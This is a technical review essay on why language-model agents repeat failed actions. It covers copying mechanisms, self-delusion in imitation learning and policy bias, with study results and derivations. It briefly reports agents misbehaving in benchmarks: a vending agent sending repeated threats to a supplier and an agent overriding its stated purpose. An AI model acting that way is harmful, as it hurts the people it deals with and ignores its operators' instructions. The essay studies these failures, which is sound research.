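In most writing, a word that has appeared once is likely to appear again. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that, across 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, the more often a word had already occurred in a passage, the more likely it was to recur. A model has to learn this pattern to predict such text well, and Yan and colleagues suggest that models then extend it to longer phrases.

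Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, tested how much the training text affects repetition. They sorted the text in each of five collections by how repetitive it was, split each collection into six parts, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive parts wrote more repetitive text, and they amplified the repetition in their training data more than tenfold. They also randomly hid repeated phrases from the model during training, which substantially reduced the loops.

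The training that turns a raw model into an assistant can also reduce repetition, depending on the training data. Llama 2, Meta's open 7-billion-parameter model, repeated 48% of its word pairs under greedy decoding. Fine-tuning on a set of instructions and answers with little repetition cut this to 15%. Fine-tuning on instructions made from Wikipedia text, which is about twice as repetitive, raised it to 54%.

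Successive actions in an episode are seldom identical, so the copying explanation also needs to cover partial matches. Yan and colleagues provide evidence that it does. They first repeated "Answer is A" in full, and after several copies the probability that LLaMA-7B would write "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. They then kept only a few tokens of a sentence fixed and replaced the rest with new random tokens in each copy. One fixed token was enough to start the effect. When two neighbouring tokens were fixed, the probability that the model would produce the second after the first reached about 0.4 after only a few copies. When other tokens separated the two, that probability was about 0.2, however wide the gap.

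An agent's history contains many such partial matches, because its calls share a format, tool names and argument names even when the values change. Copying could therefore narrow the agent to a few kinds of action without any exact repeats.

The same tendency helps models pick up a new task from a few worked examples in their context, partly by following the examples' pattern. This ability is called in-context learning. Yan and colleagues gave LLaMA-65B example exam items with the question and answer text masked, and the model still learned to reply with a letter from A to D. The tendency can also mislead a model. After examples that all ended in "True", LLaMA-65B judged a sentence about falling revenue to be positive as well.

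### How copying works inside the model

A language model contains hundreds of attention heads, components that bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of heads that together copy a sequence. The second is called an induction head. Suppose an agent's history contains the call `search_mail("Ana Ruiz")`, and the agent has just written `search_mail("` again. For simplicity, treat `search_mail("` and each word of the name as one token.

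1. When the model read the first call, the earlier head added to each token a trace of the token before it. The token "Ana" therefore carries a trace of the opening search_mail(".
2. The agent has now written the same opening again. The induction head searches the context for a token that carries a trace of it, and finds "Ana".
3. The induction head raises the probability that the next token is "Ana".
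4. If the model writes "Ana", the same search leads to "Ruiz", then to the closing bracket, until the whole call stands in the context a second time.

This procedure works for any tokens, including random ones the model has never seen together, and whether or not the first call succeeded.

Olsson and colleagues examined 34 models and found that induction heads form early in training, just as in-context learning improves sharply. In small models, switching these heads off removed much of that ability. For large models, their evidence is only correlational. They also observed heads that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, so copying may be looser than the four steps suggest. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) found that only about 3% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B showed marked induction-style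 matching.

Neurons, the simpler units between the attention layers, are also involved in repetition. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They compared each neuron's activity over the 30 tokens before a loop began and the 30 tokens after. A small number of neurons became much more active, and their activity kept growing as the loop went on.

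Hiraoka and Inui then switched these neurons off as a loop began. This stopped up to 35% of the loops, so they attribute roughly 30% of repetition to the neurons. Switching the neurons on in normal text produced loops. In one example, Gemma-2B finished its sentence about kitchen sinks and then began to copy sentences from before the intervention. This suggests that the neurons promote copying from the context. However, switching on randomly chosen neurons also caused many loops, and about 70% of the repetition remains unexplained.

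### More than one cause, and a cost to removing it

In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) studied what other abilities a model loses when they suppress its copying. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ten labelled examples of letter or word sequences, some of which followed a pattern such as XHXH, and asked it to label a new sequence.

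| Part switched off | Fall in correct labels for patterned sequences |
|---|---|
| Top 3% of induction heads | 53 to 77 percentage points |
| 250 repetition neurons in the last layers | 38 to 68 points |
| 250 repetition neurons in the middle layers | 2 to 7 points |

All three interventions also reduced loops in generated text. Switching off the heads or the late neurons badly damaged in-context learning, which an agent needs in order to follow the examples and formats in its instructions, but switching off the middle-layer neurons did little damage to it. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a theory that fits this trade-off, in which loops occur when induction heads dominate the model's output at the expense of the other heads.

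Loops that look identical can also have different causes. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave 16,000 sentence openings to Pythia, a family of open models, and 82% of the openings led to a loop under greedy decoding. For each loop, they then built a second prompt by writing the looping text out twice. Both prompts produced the same output, but the model fell into the loop by itself after the first prompt and had a pattern to copy in the second.

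The model was confident from the first cycle of the spontaneous loops, but in the copied loops it was unsure at first and grew confident as the copies accumulated. Two attention heads contributed strongly to both kinds of loop, and others to only one. In the spontaneous loops, the two shared heads reached full strength only after the sequence had repeated. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that something other than copying starts these loops, and that copying contributes once there is a repetition to copy.

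### Long conversations

Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026) extend the evidence from short texts to long episodes in *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*. They tested speech models that listen and talk at the same time. In conversations of up to an hour, the models began to repeat themselves, fell silent or talked gibberish. To test for copying, they inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, into the recent output of two models. The more often they inserted it, the more often the models said it in the next 20 seconds. In one of the models, the word that came to dominate a loop was becoming more frequent before the loop began.

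The silence and the gibberish had another cause. Both models keep only the most recent few minutes in memory, and their speech broke down after the first entry dropped out. When Kim and colleagues kept that entry, the gibberish disappeared. With a longer memory, silence and gibberish came later, but repetition did not follow this pattern. Keeping the first entry and also penalizing recently used words cut the share of conversations with repetition from 65% to 0% in one model and from 90% to 2.5% in the other. These models choose their words by sampling, so sampling alone does not prevent loops in long conversations.

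### Does an error message outweigh the copy?

Unlike a model writing a story, an agent sees whether its actions worked. When a call fails, as in the earlier example of the empty mail archive, the result is evidence against repeating it, but the text of the call in the context makes a repeat more likely. In August 2026, Gumaan measured which effect is stronger.

Gumaan tested six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, that were trained to follow instructions. He used two environments. In a simulated office, the agent uses twelve tools to look up contacts, write files and send messages. In the other environment, it repairs short Python programs and sees the real error output. Gumaan created the failing actions himself by introducing errors into correct ones, for instance by changing the tool name find_contact to find_contacts, so every model faced the same mistakes.

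The main measure is the corrective gain, G. Let C be the context before the attempt, a the failed action, and o the error message. Then

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C ⊕ (a, o)),

where π(a | C) is the probability that the model writes a in context C, and ⊕ stands, as before, for appending to the context. If G is positive, the record of the failure has made the same action less likely, as it should. If G is negative, the record has made a repeat more likely.

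To separate the effect of the string from the effect of the message, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral note, n, which says only that the system recorded the call. This splits the total into two terms:

- copying = log π(a | C ⊕ (a, n)) − log π(a | C)
- meaning = log π(a | C ⊕ (a, o)) − log π(a | C ⊕ (a, n))

The two terms add up to −G. A model that understood the error and acted on it would have a large negative meaning term.

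Here are the results for the simulated office. The gain and its two terms are in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. The repeat probability is the chance of the failed call when the candidates are the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong calls. The last column gives the share of cases in which greedy decoding would repeat the failed call exactly.

| Model | G | Copying | Meaning | Repeat probability, before and after | Exact repeats after |
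|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −23.9 | 21.7 | 2.2 | 0.14, 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | −18.6 | 16.1 | 2.5 | 0.12, 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −13.9 | 9.9 | 4.0 | 0.01, 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −21.5 | 18.3 | 2.8 | 0.01, 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −12.4 | 9.4 | 3.3 | 0.01, 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −13.9 | 11.7 | 2.2 | 0.05, 0.48 | 27% |

The gain is negative for every model. On average, the record of a failure raised the repeat probability from 0.06 to 0.54, and the string itself accounted for 83% of the change in log-probability. The error message made a repeat slightly more likely, perhaps because it names the tool and the argument again. In program repair, the error output made the models less likely to repeat the faulty program, but only by about 1 nat or less, compared with a copying term of around 70.

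The correct call also became more likely, because it shares most of its tokens with the failed one. But it gained only 4.3 nats on average, about 13 fewer than the failed call. Exact repeats rose from 0% to 19% on average, but they varied much more across models than the gain in likelihood did, and nearly all of them came from the three SmolLM2 models.

### From one token to a whole call

The average gain of −17.4 nats is about −1.03 nats per token of the call. The record of the failure therefore makes each token about 2.8 times as likely on average (e^1.03 ≈ 2.8).

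In an invented example, a call has 17 tokens, each with a probability of 0.3 before the attempt. The probability of the whole call is 0.3¹⁷, or about one in 770 million. After the failure, each token's probability rises to 0.3 × 2.8 = 0.84, and the whole call's rises to 0.84¹⁷, or about 5%, which is 40 million times higher than before.

With ordinary random sampling, the agent then repeats this exact call about once in 20 attempts, but with greedy decoding it always does, because a token with a probability of 0.84 is always the top choice. In real calls, the probabilities vary more from token to token. A token that already had a probability of 0.9 cannot become 2.8 times more likely, so most of the gain goes to improbable tokens, such as the wrong argument name. If even one token remains less likely than an alternative, greedy decoding produces a different call. This is why a model such as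 Llama-3.2-1B can have a strongly negative gain and still produce no exact repeats.

### Which records reduce the effect

If the string causes the repetition, changing the error message should have little effect and removing the string should have a large one. Gumaan tested this with two of the models. In both, the standard record raises the log-probability of a repeat by about 19 nats, and the table shows how much each change to the record alters that figure.

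| Change to the record | Effect on a repeat, in nats |
|---|---|
| Shorten the error message to a category name | −0.3, not clearly different from zero |
| Expand it with a hint on the correct arguments | −0.2, not clearly different from zero |
| Instruct the model not to repeat failed calls | +0.1, not clearly different from zero |
| Quote the failed call in the error message | +0.7 |
| Place the failure before the successful steps | −0.9 |
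| Show the same call failing twice | +3.3 |
| Show it failing three times | +4.0 |
| Replace the call with a description of the error | −16.4 |
| Replace it with a bare note that an attempt failed | −18.6 |

The copying explanation predicts this pattern. A helpful hint changes almost nothing, and a second copy of the string does harm even when it comes with a second error message. The bare note works at least as well as the description, so the benefit comes from leaving out the string, not from better wording. Across all six models, the description removed 76% of the effect.

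A control experiment tested whether any failed call in the context would have the same effect. When the context showed a different wrong call failing, the effect was about 14 nats smaller, so at least that much of it depends on the particular string. The string-specific part may be larger, because the two wrong calls were variants of the same correct call and shared many tokens.

### Why a clean retry made things worse

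Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, act freely on 24 office tasks, with up to six steps per task and greedy decoding. He counted a failed action as a repeat if an identical action had already failed in the same run. He counted a run as ending in a loop if it used all its steps and had repeated an action.

| Harness | Tasks solved | Repeats among failed actions | Runs ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
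| Standard record | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Standard record with an instruction not to repeat | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Description in place of the failed call | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Standard record, failed calls blocked | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Description, failed calls blocked | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Failed step deleted | 33% | 80% | 67% |

Blocking, which prevents the decoder from completing a string that has already failed, clearly reduced repeats. The sample was so small that the reductions from the description and from the instruction could be chance. None of the measures that act on the string increased the number of solved tasks, partly because the model often wrote ordinary prose where the harness required a call. The instruction did increase it, for reasons Gumaan could not identify.

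Deleting the failed step and trying again, which is common advice, gave by far the worst result. The deletion restores the exact context in which the model made its mistake, so greedy decoding produces the same mistake again. The 80% figure is close to the maximum, since four of five identical failures in a row are repeats. With random sampling, a retry could produce a different output, so this result applies mainly to greedy or nearly greedy agents.

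This result also qualifies the main finding. The standard record led to far fewer repeats than no record at all, although the first experiment found that the record makes a repeat more likely. The results differ because the mistakes came from different sources. In the first experiment Gumaan supplied them, and none of the models would have written those calls under greedy decoding, so their probability had a lot of room to rise. In the free runs the mistakes were the model's own first choices, so a record of the failure could hardly make them more likely, and it often led the model to choose something else. The experiments therefore show that the string pulls a model towards a repeat, but not that an agent is better off without the record of its errors.

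In one task, the agent converted 88 kilometres to miles correctly and then tried to save the result with a badly formed call. Under the standard record, it wrote the same call five times. When the decoder blocked the call, the agent kept it and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. When the harness replaced the call with a description, the agent still wrote the original call five times, with no copy of it in the context. Gumaan picked this task because it had the most repeats, so it is an extreme case. But it shows that a model can produce the same wrong call again without copying it, because the task and the tools still lead the model to that call.

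### How far the explanation reaches

The experiment on agents used only tiny models, and the evidence about larger ones conflicts. Among the three SmolLM2 models, the effect was smaller in the larger ones because they copied less, not because they made better use of the error message. A straight line fitted to all six models reaches zero effect at about 38 billion parameters, but Gumaan rejects this extrapolation. Leaving out a single model moves the estimate to anywhere from 20 to 79 billion.

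*Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) also reports that artificially activating repetition features affected GPT-2 small more than two larger models. Yan and colleagues, however, found that self-reinforcement grew stronger with size, in models of up to 65 billion parameters. The two results may be compatible, because Yan and colleagues repeated random text that gave the models no reason to stop repeating it, so models that were better at following patterns scored higher on self-reinforcement. Larger models may give more weight to the reasons an agent has to stop. Nobody has run Gumaan's measurement on a model as large as those companies use for long tasks, although it needs only a few hundred passes through the model.

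Copying also doesn't explain the first repetition in a run that starts well, because the history doesn't yet contain a loop to copy. That repetition might come from a justified second check, a chance draw, or a preference the model already had. The spontaneous loops that Mahaut and Franzon studied began with high confidence before the shared copying heads were fully active, which points to a preference. The loops that reasoning models fall into within a single answer also point to a preference.

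Self-reinforcement can turn a single repetition into a loop. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of repeating a new action, and that this chance rises to 30% after one repetition, 70% after two, and 95% after three or more. These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern that Xu and colleagues measured. The chance that a new action leads to four repetitions in a row is 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.95, or about 1%. An agent that repeats an action four times stays in the loop for about 20 more steps on average.

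Copying can produce late loops even when the risk of starting one is the same at every step, as in the constant hazard described earlier. The risk rises over an episode only if the history becomes more uniform as it grows, which gives the agent more of the same to copy. This happened to the o3-mini agent in Vending-Bench, whose history filled with identical reminders and its own near-identical replies.

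Exact copying would also repeat the same action, not produce a larger one. The agent that ate 5 units more at nearly every step than at the step before was at most copying the rule "add 5". This is conceivable, given Yan's partial matches and Olsson's heads that match similar tokens, but neither study tested number series.

This explanation implies that a record of past actions makes an agent more likely to repeat them, but in at least one other experiment such a record prevented repetition. A history can evidently have either effect, and research on copying has not yet shown which is stronger in a capable agent that has taken hundreds of varied steps.

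## Second view: the agent takes its own past actions as evidence of how to act

According to the misread-evidence explanation, the agent doesn't just copy its past actions but also draws conclusions about the world from them. People usually know more than they write down. If an engineer's log shows three restarts of the same server, the engineer probably had a reason, so a model that learns to predict such logs also learns to treat each action as evidence of what its author knew. When the model chooses the actions itself, they reflect no such extra knowledge, but the model still treats them as if they did. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this error self-delusion. On this view, an agent that has sent the same query eight times sends it again because it takes the repetition as evidence that the sender knew the answer was there.

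### The prize and the frog

Ortega and colleagues explain the error with two closed boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from many records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records don't include any information about where the prize is before the expert chooses.

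This model is a perfect predictor. Before the expert chooses, the model gives each box a probability of ½. Once the expert opens box 1, the model predicts a prize with certainty and is always right.

Now the model has to choose. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box opened. If the model updates on its own choice as it would on the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

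P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = P(a = 1 | θ = 1) P(θ = 1) / P(a = 1) = (1 × ½) / ½ = 1.

The model now assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, although the actual chance is one half. It would have assigned the same probability if it had chosen box 2.

The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, written do(a), which means that the action did not depend on θ. An agent that doesn't know where the prize is opens box 1 equally often wherever the prize is, so the choice carries no information and the belief stays where it was:

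P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = ½.

The model's probabilities are correct for the expert but are wrongly applied to the agent's own actions, so a larger model or more records would not help. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from ordinary text. Someone asks a language model who wrote a research paper, and the model guesses "Maxwell". When it predicts the next words, its context includes a statement that Maxwell is the author. People who write such statements usually know who the author is, so the model continues as if its guess were a fact.

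### When results fail to correct the belief

In the example, opening a box shows whether it is the right one. Most results in an agent's history are less conclusive. Suppose instead that the expert picks the right box 80% of the time, and that the right box gives a reward on 75% of attempts and the wrong one on 25%.

Each choice by this expert multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen box by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Each failure divides them by 0.75/0.25 = 3. Suppose a model starts with even odds, opens box 1 and fails. If it counts its own choice as the expert's, the odds become 4 to 3 in favour of box 1, so the failed attempt has made it more confident in that box. The table shows the probability it gives to box 1 after a run of failures there.

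| Failures in a row | Own choices count as evidence | Own choices count for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 25% |
| 2 | 64% | 10% |
| 5 | 81% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 95% | 0.002% |

The model can recover only if the results outweigh its own choices over time. Let q be the probability that the expert picks the right box, and let the right box pay out with probability r and the wrong one with probability 1 − r. If the model is almost certain of the wrong box and samples its actions as the expert would, its choices move the log-odds towards the wrong box by an average of (2q − 1) ln(q/(1 − q)) per step, and the results move them back by an average of (2r − 1) ln(r/(1 − r)). The two expressions have the same form, so the choices outweigh the results whenever q is greater than r. With q = 0.8 and r = 0.75, the averages are 0.83 and 0.55, and the model can stay wrong indefinitely. With the same r,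 it would have recovered if it had imitated an expert who was right only 70% of the time.

Ortega and colleagues simulated a version with five slot machine arms, in which the expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. They show three runs of 20 pulls for each of two ways of updating. When the model counted its own pulls as evidence, it settled on the best arm in one run. In another, it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times and won only five times, and in the third it also settled on a wrong arm. When the model treated its pulls as interventions, it tried more arms at first and ended up mostly pulling the best one in all three runs.

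### Imitators that latch on to an action

In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) repeated the five-arm experiment on a larger scale, varying how often the expert errs and how often the feedback is wrong. At error rates where the learner fell into the delusion, it picked an arm at random and was still pulling it after 2,000 steps of feedback, so it was right in only one episode out of five. A small change in either error rate could turn complete success into complete failure. As in the two-box calculation, a less reliable expert made the learner less prone to the delusion. A learner that treated its actions as interventions succeeded wherever the feedback carried any information.

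These learners applied Bayes' rule exactly, which no trained network does, so Swamy and colleagues also trained networks to control simulated robots that had to run at a target speed. The expert knew this speed from the start, but the learner did not. Networks that learned only from the expert's records did worse when they could also see the last five time steps, even though that history contained clues to the speed. Swamy and colleagues call this problem latching. Researchers have also found it in self-driving cars, where a network that sees its recent steering or braking tends to continue it.

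Latching looks like copying from the outside, but a copying agent repeats an action because the string is in its context, while a deluded agent repeats it because it has become more confident that the action is right. An experimenter could tell the two apart by showing an agent the same history labelled once as the work of an expert and once as the output of a random number generator. Self-delusion predicts much less repetition under the second label, while pure copying predicts no difference.

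### Errors that lead the imitator off its training data

An imitator can also go wrong when no information is hidden from it. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) studied a learner that trains on an expert's runs and then acts alone. The learner's first mistake can put it in a situation the expert never entered, where its training gives it little guidance and it is likely to make more mistakes. Ross and Bagnell showed that the expected total loss from these mistakes can grow with the square of the episode's length.

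*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple derivation of how failures grow with episode length. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε at each step, and its first error makes it fail at that step and every later one. In an episode of T steps, the first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ and leads to T − t + 1 failed steps. For small ε, summing over all t gives an expected total of about εT²/2 failed steps. With ε = 0.001, the expected total is 4.9 for an episode of 100 steps and 18.8 for one of 200. If the learner recovered after each error and failed at only one step, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2.

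The chance of a first error is the same at every step here, as in the constant hazard described earlier. Total error still grows quadratically because the agent fails to recover after that first error.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert states what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on those answers. The extra cost is then roughly uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover quickly, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

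The quadratic result describes a worst case, and later work limits it further. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses learners that minimise the logarithmic loss, as language models do in pretraining. When the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the bound on the difference between the learner's runs and the expert's depends on the number of demonstrations and the range of policies the learner can choose from, but not on the length of the episode. The guarantee holds only if the learner can represent the expert's policy, which it cannot do when it lacks the expert's information. Self-delusion arises in that case, so the guarantee does not cover it.

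A better imitator therefore has less compounding error, because that error starts from imperfect imitation, but even a perfect predictor is subject to self-delusion.

*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence of compounding in language model agents. The study compared the histories of coding agents trained on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs with Claude's own histories on ten tasks. Each history was converted into a vector to measure the distance between the two groups at each turn. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose steeply until turn 30 and then kept rising, while two samples of Claude's own runs stayed close together. However, a history includes every earlier difference, so a growing distance does not prove that the agents' decisions were getting worse.

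### How much the results in a history count

The answer in the two-box calculation depends on how much weight the model gives to an action compared with its result. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) measured something similar in language models in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*. They put earlier attempts at a task into the context, each with its score, and had the model try again. The tasks were short programs and a text game about school science experiments.

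Seeing earlier attempts improved the results, but the scores contributed little. Qwen-3.5-9B, an open model, improved by almost the same amount when Kwon and colleagues replaced the scores with random numbers, removed them, or reversed them so that the worst attempt appeared to be the best. They then gave six models a fixed set of attempts at programming tasks. Attempts with their true scores led to better results than no history in 147 of 360 combinations of task and model. The true scores also beat both random and reversed scores in only 14 of those 147.

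A further test with Qwen-3.5-9B measured how often the model rewrote a particular program from its history.

| What the context contains | Rewrites the worst attempt | Rewrites the best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| The task only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Ten attempts without scores | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Ten attempts with true scores | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, with this attempt's score reversed | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Ten attempts, all scored zero | 2.3% | 1.7% |
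| True scores and an instruction to try something different | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| A written summary instead of the attempts | 0.5% | 1.9% |

True scores make the model repeat the worst program less and the best one more, but the effect is small. Including the worst program in the context without any scores raised its log-probability by 0.416 nats per token. The rise was 0.360 with true scores and 0.474 with this program's score reversed, each within about 14% of the figure without scores. Even with its low score attached, the worst program was more than three times as likely to reappear as without any history.

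Self-delusion requires this imbalance, in which an action in the history counts for much more than its result. But copying predicts it too, and one of the experiments favours copying. Kwon and colleagues shuffled the lines of the earlier programs or inserted errors that stopped them from running, and the model did as well with these as with the originals. If it had been inferring what a knowledgeable programmer was trying to do, scrambled code should have helped it less. The summaries don't settle which explanation is right, because they both removed the code and stated what was wrong with it.

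The tests covered models with up to 9 billion parameters and some mid-sized commercial ones, but none known to exceed 100 billion. The balance may shift with model size. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested Google's Gemma2 models on slot machine tasks with ten arms. The 2-billion-parameter model became more certain of an action the more often it appeared in the context, even when the action earned low rewards, while the 27-billion-parameter model became less certain as repetitions accumulated.

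### Inferring a character

The hidden fact can also be who is writing. A model trained on text by many people has to infer from the context what kind of person the author is. If the context is the model's own history, it may infer a character from its past behaviour and then behave as that character would. An agent whose history is full of mistakes would then keep making them, which is one possible reading of the self-conditioning experiments.

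Douglas and colleagues use a card game to show how a wrong assumption about who is acting distorts choices. A player picks a heart or a diamond three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. A model learns from players who choose at random, and then has to play as a winner would. Random players who start with a diamond win only one time in four, because most of them pick a heart later. Two-thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart, and the model does so two-thirds of the time. After a first diamond, the model would have picked the remaining diamonds correctly, but it bases its first choice on how the random players would have continued.

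In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for changes of character inside three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the models' internal activity as the models played 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a bard, and compared the average with the activity of the same models as an ordinary assistant. The difference defines a direction, the assistant axis, along which each reply has a position. When Lu and colleagues pushed the models far from the assistant end, two of the three switched to mystical, theatrical prose. This resembles the late messages in Vending-Bench, such as the stage direction for silence, although nobody measured the internal activity of the models in that benchmark.

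Lu and colleagues then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models moved steadily away from the assistant end when the conversation was about emotional problems or the nature of AI, but stayed close to it when they were helping with coding or writing. Agents mostly do similar bounded technical work, so on this evidence few of them should lose their character just because an episode is long.

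In these conversations, the content of the latest user message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how its position changed from one reply to the next. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than the previous position, which is some evidence that the model does not infer its character mainly from its own earlier replies. But they did not include the previous position in the same regression, so it could still have some influence, and the user's message is partly a response to what the model said.

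That second route may matter when agents talk to each other. Each agent's reply is the other's latest message, so a dramatic tone can build up between them even if neither gives much weight to its own past. Andon Labs found the most inflated language in such exchanges.

Lu and colleagues also prevented the models' activity from moving too far from the assistant end. This cut the models' harmful replies to prompts that assigned them a dangerous character by nearly 60%, without lowering their scores on tests of ability. Applying the same intervention in a long agent episode would be a good test of the character variant. If the agent still repeated or escalated its actions, a change of character could not be the cause.

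### When nothing is hidden

Self-delusion can occur only when the expert knew something the model can't observe. If the model can see the prize through a glass lid on the expert's box, it learns nothing new from its own choice, so conditioning on that choice and intervening on it lead to the same prediction. Ortega and colleagues therefore expect little harm where observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

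BioBlue's results are hard to explain on this view, because its agents saw the full state at every step and still failed. The agent that kept eating didn't need to look at its past actions to know whether it had eaten enough.

This view could be defended in two ways, but both have problems. First, the agent may have inferred a hidden purpose from its history, since someone who eats 5 units more each time presumably has a reason. Ortega and colleagues allow the hidden fact to be an author's intention. But the prompt stated the purpose, so the inference would have to override an explicit instruction. This defence also doesn't explain why the agents coped with one level and not with two. Second, models may learn to treat recorded actions as evidence even when nothing is hidden, because in most text the author knows more than the model. That is plausible, but an agent that relies on its history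 regardless of what it can see is hard to distinguish from one that copies.

This view fits the vending agents much better. They could not see whether a delivery had arrived or whether a supplier was honest. A reader who assumes that whoever wrote Claude 3.5 Haiku's daily threats knew the facts would take each threat as further evidence of fraud. Gemini's long search for the tea in Pokémon fits for the same reason, because each hour of searching makes it look more likely that there was a good reason to search.

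The timing also fits these cases better than others. In the simulations, the delusion usually takes hold within a few steps, when the agent has the least information and its first choices have the most influence. If an agent works sensibly for a hundred steps and then locks on to one action, the delusion can explain the change only if something new became uncertain, such as when a delivery failed to appear. In BioBlue, nothing new became uncertain at step 31 or step 67.

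### Training on the model's own episodes

The inference is wrong because the model learned it from someone else's actions, so training on its own actions could correct it. Ortega and colleagues describe a procedure in which the model picks a box and an expert who can see the prize then names the right one. Training raises the probability of the expert's answer, while the model's own choice stays in the history. When the model picks box 1, the expert names box 2 in half of the episodes, so the model learns that its own choice doesn't indicate where the prize is. Reinforcement learning can also correct the inference, without an expert, because the model learns from how often its own choices fail.

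Douglas and colleagues tested this with a small network and a simulated padlock. The lock had 15 switches, and the last five positions of its code changed from game to game. The network learned from experts who knew the code, so it predicted that the lock would open however it set the switches. Further training on its own games, with the failures labelled, cut their measure of delusion from 1.39 to 0.18. The network had learned to predict failure, but the share of locks it opened barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

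Two studies of coding agents show that the source of the correct answer matters. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, let a 4-billion-parameter student model take some of the steps in each episode, and trained it on what a stronger model would have done at every step. The student solved 27.3% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 22.9% after plain imitation of the stronger model's runs. Lauffer and colleagues let the student start each run and the expert finish it. When they added these runs to the training of a 32-billion-parameter model, it scored 40.0%, compared with 36.0% after plain imitation on a similar number of runs. When they also trained the model on the student's part of each run, the score fell to 31.8%.

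A model can learn bad habits even from successful runs. Lauffer and colleagues removed any run in which the agent took the same action three times in a row or issued 20 file-reading commands in a row. This filter removed only 3.6% of the runs for the larger model, all of which had solved their task, but leaving them in lowered the model's score from 40.0% to 36.4%.

Neither study shows that correction on the agent's own episodes reduces loops more than plain imitation does. In the 4-billion-parameter model, plain imitation had already cut the unfinished runs that an AI judge classified as loops from about 36 to about 3 out of 466, which left almost nothing to improve. With either kind of training, Lauffer's larger model submitted no solution in about 18% of runs, and an AI judge attributed about half of those runs to loops, though the corrected agents solved more tasks. If misread evidence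 were the main cause of these loops, training that targets it should have reduced them.

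## Third view: the bias is in the policy before the episode begins

According to the policy-bias explanation, an agent sends the same useless query eight times because training made that query its most probable choice in that situation. Each failed search leaves the situation almost unchanged, so the agent makes the same choice again. Self-reinforcement may strengthen this preference later but did not create it. The best evidence comes from reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer and sometimes get stuck partway through.

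### Loops in a chain of thought

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave nine open reasoning models 60 problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. For each model and problem, they drew 20 responses of up to 30,000 tokens at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 consecutive units of text (a 30-gram) appeared in it at least 20 times. The table gives the results at temperature 0.

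| Model | Responses that loop |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 32 billion | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, 8 billion | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3, 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ, 32 billion | 4% |

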